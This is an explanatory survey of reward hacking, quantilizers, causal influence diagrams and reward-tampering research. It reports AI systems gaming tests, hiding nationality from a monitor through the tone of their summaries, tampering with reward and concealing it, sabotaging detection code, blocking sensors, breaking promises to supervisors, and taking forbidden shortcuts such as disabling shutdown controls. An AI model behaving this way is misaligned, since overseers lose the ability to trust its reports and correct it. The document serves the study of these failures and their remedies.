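For best-of-n sampling with n = 100, the KL divergence from the model's own distribution is at most 3.6 nats, and the largest log-ratio between the two distributions is ln 100, or 4.6. The selected response beats 99% of the model's responses on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same largest ratio but beats 99.5% on average, as Taylor's theorem on quantilizers would lead one to expect.

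Editing the model's instructions changes the base distribution. Wahi describes a system whose instructions came to include an automated judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge's approval of the system's reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. A limit of n relative to the new base distribution gives no limit relative to the old one.

### Why a KL limit is weaker than a ratio limit

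Best-of-100 sampling and a policy trained with a KL limit can both have a KL divergence of about 3.6 nats from the original model but very different worst cases. If the original model produces a disastrous response one time in a billion, best-of-100 does so at most one time in ten million. The trained policy could do so about 20% of the time and otherwise behave exactly like the original. This is possible because KL divergence averages the log-ratio over the policy's responses, so the disastrous response, with a log-ratio of about 19, contributes only a fifth of that to the average.

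*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a flawed reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward with no more utility than the original model, despite the KL penalty.

Suppose the error exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t², so errors above a million occur one time in a trillion. A policy that produces such errors one time in a thousand, and otherwise copies the original model, has a KL divergence from it of only about 0.02 nats, yet its average reward rises by at least 1,000. By choosing even rarer errors, the policy can raise its reward further with an even smaller KL divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 cannot do this, because it can multiply the average overestimate by at most 100.

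Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty can raise true utility without limit when errors are light-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare much faster than with heavy-tailed errors. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they caution that future sources of reward could have heavy tails, since heavy-tailed distributions are common elsewhere.

A KL limit still has advantages over some alternatives, such as a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences between probabilities. If an action has zero probability under the base policy, it also has zero probability under any policy with a finite KL divergence from the base policy. A total variation limit does not guarantee this. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even when the base policy imitates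 trusted people perfectly.

### Coverage

Best-of-n also needs a base distribution that produces good responses often enough to find them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with a coverage profile, defined as

Cov_N = Pr[π(y)/π̂(y) ≥ N],

where π̂ is the model, π is the distribution it should match, and y is a response drawn from π. It gives the share of desired responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so a lower value is better. KL divergence is the average of the same log-ratio, and coverage describes its tail.

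Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. In a graph-reasoning task, they found that coverage could get worse during training even as KL divergence kept improving. For large N, coverage was the better predictor of success. Nobody can estimate either quantity in general, because both depend on the unknown probabilities under π. One exception is when a model is trained to copy another model whose probabilities are available.

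A model with good coverage gives enough probability to good responses, but it can still give too much to disastrous ones for a safety bound, which requires that probability to be very low.

Reinforcement learning can also destroy coverage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses REINFORCE, a basic method on which several common training algorithms build. In its example, the original model gives the best response at least one time in six. Training steadily raises the average reward but makes the best response exponentially rare along the way, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty towards the original model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit improvement pulls back strongly only after the best response has become rare.

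Huang and colleagues show that developers can fix this by repeatedly resetting the reference, so that the penalty keeps the model close to its most recent version. Training then reaches near-optimal reward efficiently. The drawback for safety is that the penalty no longer compares the model with the original. If each of six stages can make a response ten times as likely, together they can make it a million times as likely, the same factor as for six separate quantilized decisions.

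### Reward hacking at large n

If we pick the highest-scoring of n responses, a larger n raises the expected score but may lower the true quality. Suppose a response's true value equals its rank by score, scaled from 0 to 1, except that the top 1% are worthless responses that get high scores by mistake. The expected true value of the chosen response is then (n/(n + 1)) · 0.99ⁿ⁺¹. It is 0.49 for a single response, peaks at 0.81 around n = 10, and falls to 0.36 at n = 100 and almost zero at n = 1,000.

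*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that as n grows, the true reward of best-of-n rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once. Wahi illustrates why distance from the original model does not determine which of these happens. If every score is too high by the same amount, the ranking is still perfect and a larger n does no harm. If the scorer badly overrates a fairly common response, best-of-n may exploit the error even when n is small.

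Since there is at most one peak, developers can search for it. The same paper's HedgeTune algorithm does this using a sample of responses with both measured and true scores. In one test, where the two scores disagreed only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. When a reward model's scores conflicted with true quality throughout, the best setting was no selection. The method needs true scores for calibration, so it cannot protect against harms that nobody knows how to score.

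Researchers disagree about how much best-of-n needs fixing. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) found it suboptimal for expected reward and proposed a variant with a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from the original model. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead judge methods by win rate, which is how often a response beats one from a comparison model. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure if the reward model usually ranks pairs of typical responses correctly. The chi-squared variant can do arbitrarily worse than their own alternative.

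Best-of-n can still exploit the reward model when n is too large, so Sriraman and Block add a different penalty. For a chosen number M, it measures how much probability the new policy gives to responses beyond M times their original probability. This excess is zero exactly when the policy satisfies a quantilizer's ratio limit with q = 1/M. It is also the smallest δ that satisfies the inequality for differential privacy in one direction, with M = e^ε. They prove that, with suitable tuning, this variant's performance, measured by win rate, does not decay as n grows. Win rate counts a slightly worse response and a disastrous one each as one loss.

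## Reading incentives from a causal influence diagram

Quantilizers limit the damage an agent can do with a flawed utility function. Designers can also examine the set-up before training to work out what an agent would gain by influencing particular things, such as a user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues showed how to do this with a diagram of the agent and its surroundings, even if the designers don't know how the agent works inside.

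### The diagram

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent what it tries to maximise, and the remaining nodes represent facts about the world. No arrows leave a utility node, and arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe when it chooses.

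Everitt and colleagues' main example is the system that chooses a user's posts, which aims for as many clicks as possible. Its diagram has these arrows:

- original opinions → the system's model of those opinions → posts
- original opinions → later opinions
- posts → later opinions → clicks
- posts → clicks

The designers want the system to show posts that match the user's interests, not to polarise her so that her clicks become easier to predict.

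The diagram shows only what affects what. A full model adds a function for every node except the decision. Each function determines its node's value from the nodes that point to it and some random factors. The agent's policy is the function for the decision, and an optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

### Response incentives

A policy responds to a variable if intervening on that variable would sometimes change the decision. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

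Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences later grades, while gender affects neither. Every optimal predictor uses the school, so changing a student's race, and with it her school, would sometimes change the prediction. This creates a response incentive on race, even though race is not an input to the predictor. Gender is an input, but it adds no useful information, so there is no response incentive on it.

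To find possible response incentives, we delete the arrows into the decision from observations that cannot help the agent. A response incentive on a variable is possible exactly when a directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) still leads from that variable to the decision. If no such path remains, some optimal policy ignores the useless observations and so does not respond to the variable. In the university's case, removing the predictor's access to the high school removes the incentive on race.

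Some response incentives are desirable. For example, designers want an agent to respond to its off switch.

### Instrumental control incentives

An instrumental control incentive exists when an agent's influence on a variable makes a difference to its utility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user clicks as follows:

| | Calm user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical posts | 3 clicks | 1 click |
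| Political posts | 2 clicks | 6 clicks |

Political posts make a calm user angry, while apolitical posts don't change her mood. If she starts out calm, apolitical posts get three clicks and political posts get six, so the optimal policy is to show political posts.

To find out whether this gain depends on her opinions, we keep the political posts on her screen but give her the opinions she would have had after apolitical posts. She is then calm, and clicks twice. The difference between six clicks and two is the effect that the choice of posts has through her opinions.

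The formal definition makes the same comparison. Let U be the agent's total utility, X the variable and d an alternative decision. X_d is the value X would have taken under d, and U_{X_d} is the utility if X took that value while the agent's actual decision continued to affect everything else. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d} | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes]

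for some d. This is a nested counterfactual, since it places one "what if" inside another. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain it by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if changing the first copy changes the agent's utility.

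The definition excludes things that would help the agent but are outside its influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) notes that under an earlier definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

### The path criterion and its proof

A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. The recommender's diagram has such a path through the user's later opinions (posts → later opinions → clicks), but not through her original opinions, because the posts cannot affect opinions she held before seeing them.

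The proof that a missing path rules out the incentive is short. If there is no path from decision to utility through X, there are two possibilities:

1. No directed path leads from the decision to X. Then X has the same value whatever the agent decides, so X_d = X, and replacing X with X_d changes nothing.
2. No directed path leads from X to any utility node. Then utility is the same whatever value X takes, so replacing X with X_d again makes no difference.

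In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, so the incentive cannot exist.

This argument holds for any policy, good or bad, and for any functions the nodes might have, so designers can rule out an incentive without knowing how strongly posts affect opinions or opinions affect clicks. Conversely, Everitt and colleagues prove that whenever the path exists, some choice of functions produces the incentive. A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible. If calm and angry users clicked equally often, for example, the recommender would gain nothing by changing anyone's mood.

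### Changing the reward to remove the path

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts how often she would click on each post, given her original opinions. The posts still affect her later opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the reward, so no path from the posts to the reward runs through them. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, which leads it to show posts that suit her.

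For the calm user in the table, the model predicts three clicks on apolitical posts and two on political ones. The optimal policy is now to show apolitical posts.

The redesign works only if the predictions describe the original user. If the model learns from people whose opinions earlier posts have already changed, its predictions may include the effects of manipulation. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post on its own. Regular retraining could also restore the path for a recommender that earns reward over a long period, because today's posts would change users' opinions, which would change their clicks and then the next model's predictions.

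*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the idea. It calls a part of the world, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. The paper's method scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action. With apolitical posts as the default, political posts score two for the calm user and apolitical posts score three.

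These scores depend on a counterfactual, and Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot generally identify such effects more than one step ahead. Designers therefore need a causal model they trust, or a simulator in which they can set the delicate part to its default value.

### Why the outputs do not show the incentive

A recommender rewarded for real clicks will show political posts to a user who is already angry, and so will one rewarded for predicted clicks. Their logs look the same, but only the first recommender's set-up allows an incentive to change users' opinions.

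Testing both recommenders on calm users could reveal a difference in behaviour, but not necessarily its cause. The second recommender might show political posts to a calm user because its click model is inaccurate. The first might show apolitical posts because it has not yet learned how political posts affect users. An incentive concerns what every optimal policy would gain through a variable, but training may not have produced an optimal policy. To tell whether the incentive exists, we need to know what the reward depends on and how the agent's choices affect it.

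Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that different training algorithms can have different diagrams, so designers can compare the algorithms' incentives before choosing one.

### Influence without an incentive

A system can still influence a variable after its incentive to do so has been removed. Suppose another calm user follows politics closely and would click four times on political posts even if she stayed calm. The redesigned recommender shows her political posts, because four clicks are more than three, and she becomes angry. Every optimal policy changes her opinions, but there is no instrumental control incentive on them because the change does not increase the system's reward.

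*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines an "impact incentive" as an agent's tendency to influence a variable, either as a means to utility or as a side effect. Designers who want to rule out all influence on users' opinions need a concept that covers both.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that removing a control incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. A stable system is like a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut under random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and hear influences from many directions, but they offer this only as a hypothesis and call proving stability an open challenge. A recommender that shows posts to the same person every day for years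 might do a lot of harm without any incentive to do so.

### Incentives that an agent has not learned to act on

An agent can also have an incentive without acting on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can improve their performance by changing the data they will receive later. It calls an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training, pursued if the learner does act on it, and hidden if it is present but not revealed.

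They built two small "unit tests" in which a learner that detects a hidden incentive should easily be able to act on it. In the first, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is certain to be 0 at the next step, so a poor prediction now makes the next step easier.

In the second test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

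| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always defect. Cooperating would show that it had started to give up immediate reward to increase its future reward.

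Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning a learner's settings. It trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, although the reward and the measure of prediction error had not changed. Someone who tested only the original set-up would have had no warning of this.

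One explanation is that the selection step rewards performance over a longer period than the learner considers. Krueger and colleagues tested this by switching the outer stage of training to a method that maximised total reward over each interval. Learners cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, as this explanation predicts.

But population-based training also produced cooperation with intervals of one step. The likely cause is correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too and so tends to have a higher score when selection happens. In a diagram where the decision is the current action, no path leads from it to the previous move. If the decision is the whole policy, there is a path, because the policy also chose the previous move. Population-based training selects whole learners, so the second diagram represents it better.

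A simple form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, failed without any outer stage. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Its experience was mostly of cooperation following cooperation, with a reward of 0, and defection following defection, with a reward of −0.5, so cooperating could look about as good as defecting. Cooperating was a mistake under the learner's own objective, since defecting always gives a higher immediate reward, so a diagram that assumes optimal behaviour would not have predicted it.

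Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users' interests and loyalty changed in response to what it showed them. Population-based training improved its accuracy faster, but also made users' interests shift sooner and further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with more than about 60% accuracy, so a test of weaker ones would have missed it. The simulation assumed that articles change users' interests, so it does not measure how large such effects are in real life.

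The proposed remedy was to move learners between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from its own earlier moves. This brought behaviour in the unit tests close to normal, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

### What the diagram leaves out

The conclusions drawn from a causal influence diagram depend on whether its arrows are right. If designers leave out the effect of posts on opinions, or the selection stage around a learner, they may conclude that an incentive is absent when it isn't. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that analysts must know the causal relationships, but note that many of these follow directly from how the designers built the agent and its objective. For example, the designers of a recommender know whether its reward comes from real or predicted clicks,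 but they are much less likely to know everything that affects a user's opinions. Causal relationships that change over time are also hard to represent in a diagram.

The criterion does not measure the strength of an incentive. The recommender's diagram looks the same whether angering users doubles their clicks or adds one click in a million. Designers who find several possible incentives cannot tell from the diagram which one matters most.

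Predicting behaviour from an incentive also requires an assumption about the agent. Carey, Langlois and colleagues assume that it is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. A weak learner may never discover a manipulation that would increase its reward, and a capable one may have learned a goal different from the reward in its designers' diagram. The missing path in that diagram would not rule out incentives created by the learned goal.

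The basic criterion covers one agent making one decision. For a series of decisions, analysts can hold the later ones fixed or treat the whole policy as a single decision. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes a case that the criterion still misses. In an actor-critic system, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's score depends directly on its action, so no path from action to score runs through the state of the world. But the critic learns to predict real rewards, which depend on the state, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state. The redesigned recommender would have the same problem if its click model learned to predict the clicks of manipulated users.

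### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

The most direct application to language models is to their training. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The overseer judges each action without seeing what it leads to. The paper uses the path criterion to prove that an ordinary agent has incentives to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has no such incentives beyond the current step.

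In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the task well. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so trivial code could pass them. It earned high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA removed the path from the choice of tests to the later reward for code. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did much better on the separate tests. The comparison used ten random seeds for each method.

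The theorem still leaves the agent an incentive to influence the overseer, for example by making a bad action look promising. It also covers only what reinforcement learning rewards, so a model might still carry out a harmful plan because of something it learned elsewhere, such as a character its developers tried to give it. The *MONA* paper warns that the method may also prevent agents from learning good strategies that the overseer does not understand. The paper does not recommend the method for current systems, because the risks they pose are still limited.

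*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language-model agent draw a causal influence diagram of its task, consult it when choosing actions and revise it as it learns more. This may help the agent notice risks, but because the agent draws the diagram itself, a missing path is not independent evidence about its incentives. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to define the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, calls diagram analysis "descriptive" and instead designs rewards for personal agents, such as more computing power after good work.

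A diagram of a finished language-model agent is hard to draw because it is unclear what belongs in the utility node. The agent first learned to predict text, then was trained further with several kinds of reward, and may receive no reward at all once in use. The unit tests of 2020 have the same problem. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post about them, explains that they evaluate learning algorithms, not models. A tester could describe the goal in a prompt, but the result might depend on the wording, or the model might just be imitating people who plan ahead. According to the post, it is more informative to fine-tune the model on immediate reward in the test environment and see whether it still gives up some of that reward to get more later.

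Researchers therefore still rely on behavioural tests for finished agents. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a useful shortcut, such as taking another team's computing budget or disabling a shutdown control. Most versions of the tasks prohibited the shortcut. The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these. When the official procedure could not succeed, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the standard version.

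In one pair of versions, the shortcut is permitted in both but useful in only one. Comparing the agent's behaviour across the two is close to removing the arrow from a variable to utility and observing whether behaviour changes, and a tester can do it without knowing the agent's true objective. But the comparison covers only the shortcuts in the benchmark, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their labels describe what an agent did without attributing it to a particular cause.

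## Removing the incentive to tamper with reward

A cleaning robot that covers its dirt sensor may collect reward without cleaning anything. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term reward tampering for this kind of inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. Exploiting a badly chosen score does not count as tampering. The Coastrunners agent, for example, circled to collect boosts but did not interfere with the scoring system.

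Everitt and colleagues look for designs under which an agent would gain nothing by tampering with its reward process. Designers could instead try to isolate or encrypt the process, but the researchers expect a capable enough agent to get around most such defences.

### Three kinds of tampering

An agent's reward usually comes from a program called the reward function, which takes in information about the world and returns a number. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists three ways to tamper with it:

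- **Wireheading:** the agent rewrites the program.
- **Feedback tampering:** the agent influences the people whose feedback trains the program.
- **Input tampering:** the agent feeds the program false information, as the robot does when it covers its sensor.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first two with a simple grid. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and at each step it receives

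reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds, so they intend a = 1 and b = −1. By mistake, the program starts with a = −1 and b = 1. A user standing on one tile corrects both numbers if the agent passes. Two other tiles flip a and b between −1 and 1 when the agent steps on them.

An optimal reinforcement learning agent sets both numbers to 1 and collects everything. One diamond and one rock then earn it 2 points per step, compared with at most 1 under the original or corrected settings. In the causal influence diagram, this incentive follows the path action → later settings → reward. The designers want the agent to earn reward only through the path action → positions of the objects → reward.

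### Judging plans by the current reward function

One way to remove the first path is to have the agent score all its predicted futures with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007. Let R(S; Θ) be the reward for state S under settings Θ. At step k, the agent maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of Σ R(S_t; Θ_t),

summing over future steps t. The agent cannot change Θ_k, which came before its action, and later settings no longer affect the total directly.

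The agent's actions can still affect its reward indirectly, by changing the later reward settings, which change its later actions and therefore the later states that determine reward. An agent that currently values rocks can foresee that it would start removing them after meeting the user. If it takes this into account, it will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. It now has an incentive to resist correction, even though it no longer wants to inflate its reward.

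To remove this incentive as well, designers can make the agent plan as if its current settings would govern all its later actions. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles that change the settings. Its direct route takes it past the user, so it ends up collecting diamonds.

However, an agent that is indifferent to correction will not seek it out or protect its reward function from accidental damage. It may also waste effort by pushing rocks into the goal area and later pushing them out. The argument assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

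Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea of judging changes by current values into a practical training method. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the method briefly trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies by the agent's current estimate of future reward, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. If that estimate is always within ε of true performance, the policy trained with an accepted experience is at most 2ε worse than the one trained without it.

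Opryshko and colleagues tested a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which a switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10 points instead of −1. The ordinary agent exploited the switch, while an agent using the new method did about as well as one trained on the true reward. The same pattern appeared in three other grids and three simulated robot tasks.

The method needs some initial data free of tampering. In the grids, this came from versions of the environment where tampering was impossible. The method also needs extra computation and a way to predict what each copy would do. Most of the experiments used the environment's true dynamics for these predictions. Since the method protects the agent's current values, it would presumably also discard experience that came from a justified correction.

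### Learning what the user wants

An agent can instead treat the user's wishes as an unknown fact and learn about them from feedback. Its objective depends on the wishes themselves, which it cannot influence, so the arrow from feedback to reward disappears. Corrupting the feedback would only leave the agent less informed about its objective. In the grid, if this agent knows the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds.

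The remaining path, action → feedback → later actions → reward, gives the agent an incentive to get more informative feedback. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that the agent might interrogate the user forcefully.

Designers must also specify in advance how people's feedback relates to what they want. The agent can't learn this relationship from data, because it never observes what people want directly. If the designers get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative, or trust feedback that it has corrupted.

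In a related design, the agent optimises the reward function it predicts the user would have supplied if the agent had followed some harmless policy, such as walking to the user and standing still. For example, if it predicts that the user would have asked for diamonds, it collects diamonds. The agent gains nothing by manipulating the real user, because that does not change the hypothetical feedback, but it still has an incentive to find out what that feedback would have been.

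This avoids having to specify how feedback relates to wishes, but the agent needs an accurate causal model of how the user gives feedback. The agent may also ignore real corrections that the user would not have made in the hypothetical case. For example, if the agent breaks something and the user objects, the agent may disregard the objection because nothing would have broken if the agent had not acted.

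Both designs can require a lot of computation. Everitt and colleagues also suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in its learning process, so that the user can switch to a simpler reward function if the learning goes wrong.

### Rewarding beliefs about the world

Input tampering leaves the reward function intact, so the designs above do not prevent it. In a second grid, the agent's camera sees four tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the camera's view of the goal area. The agent can stick pictures of diamonds on the lens. An optimal agent covers the whole view with them and then goes to the goal area. The tampering affects reward through the path action → camera → observation → reward.

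In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that remembers sticking pictures on its lens should not believe it is looking at real diamonds, so it gets no reward for them.

This design removes the arrow from observation to reward. But observations still affect beliefs, so the diagram still contains the path action → camera → observation → belief → reward, and the path criterion cannot rule out the incentive. The protection depends on the agent having accurate beliefs and the reward function interpreting them correctly.

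The agent's beliefs may be difficult to read. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence that a tile contains a diamond as (0.9, 0.1), and an updated model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first model would encourage the wrong behaviour with the second. An agent that anticipates this may have an incentive to prevent updates to its predictive model. Designers can remove that incentive by making the agent plan as if the current model would stay in use. The agent must also sometimes be able to observe whether it has finished the task, or its beliefs will contain nothing for the reward function to use.

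Designers could also base reward on the full history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, a reward function that gives reward only for following that policy avoids input tampering. But designers who already know such a policy could program it directly.

### MONA's experiments and costs

MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains an agent without letting rewards at later steps reinforce earlier actions, and relies on an overseer's approval to account for long-term consequences. Besides the programming task described earlier, they tested it on a simple case of sensor tampering. An agent earns a point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. Agents that optimised reward over many steps learned to block the camera with one box and then push both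 into the hole, but the MONA agent did not.

When the overseer's approval was noisier, the agent needed to optimise over more steps to do the task well, and longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, though, the agent performed well without tampering at some intermediate horizon.

In another experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on each loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

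Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor detected almost no mentions of nationality. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on each application, leaving the correct decision the same, the model's performance fell sharply. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as it could have without using nationality, and changing the nationality had little effect on its performance.

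This result depended on keeping outcomes out of the overseer's judgement. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the trained model again learned to encode nationality. The summary could again affect reward through the frozen model's decision, a path that MONA is meant to remove.

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that checks for the known test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Developers therefore need to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge.

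MONA may rule out some good strategies, such as Move 37, a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, for a MONA agent to learn.

### From a missing incentive to safe behaviour

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested whether removing the link between a model's self-assigned grade and its reward changes what the model learns. They trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own work. In one condition, the grade was the reward, while in another, the model still graded itself but its reward came from an external measure of quality.

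On a summarisation task, models' grades for their own work exceeded the true scores by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when it wasn't. So breaking the link between grade and reward removed much of the inflation, but the models remained overconfident for other reasons. On arithmetic and sentiment classification, where the right answer is clear, the gap was close to zero or negative when the grade wasn't the reward.

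To conclude from a missing path that a trained system will not tamper, we need three premises:

1. The diagram includes every way in which tampering could bring reward.
2. Training produces a policy that pursues the reward in the diagram.
3. Nothing else teaches the system to tamper.

The first premise can fail because of a small design choice, as when Farquhar and colleagues used a frozen model to judge summaries. It can also fail because of something outside the main training loop, such as the selection between learners that Krueger and colleagues studied.

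### Whether trained agents pursue reward

The second premise is harder to defend. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, because this had worked in training. An agent that has learned such a goal might tamper with its reward to protect the goal from further training. Everitt and colleagues analyse only the training objective, not the goals a trained model might learn.

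Alex Turner argued in 2022 that we should not think of reward as the agent's goal. On his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and an agent can learn to earn reward reliably without having any concept of reward. A robot that has never covered its sensor has never received reward for covering it, so it might not do so even if the diagram contains a path. This is a good objection to predicting tampering from an incentive alone. But it also weakens the inference that an agent won't tamper if the path is missing, because we can't determine from the diagram what the agent has learned to want.

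When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, ordinary tests cannot show whether a model has learned to pursue reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

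They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish only by breaking the promise. They tested two checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, neither of which had received safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
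| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which models could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the checkpoints followed the grader more often when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was among those other three authorities. The increase was clear on average across 14 evaluations but weaker or uncertain on some. The invented documents might also have favoured one side in ways the researchers did not notice.

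These results count against a strong version of Turner's view, because reinforcement learning seems to have made these checkpoints more responsive to beliefs about reward. But a model can follow a grader's preferences without tampering with the grader. The rates also come from unreleased checkpoints in test scenarios, so they are not estimates for the o3 that customers used.

### Learning to tamper from other training

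The third premise fails if a model learns to cheat in one setting and carries the habit into another. In an early example, reported in 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks it could exploit, beginning with flattery of users' political views. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had not seen in training. The model changed its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also altered tests to hide the change. A model without this training never tampered in 100,000 trials.

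In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat in coding environments from the company's real training also behaved badly in other ways. They gave the model information about ways to cheat, and it learned to use them. When they later asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the spread to other bad behaviour, but Højmark and colleagues cite 2026 work which found that this remedy can still leave undesirable effects.

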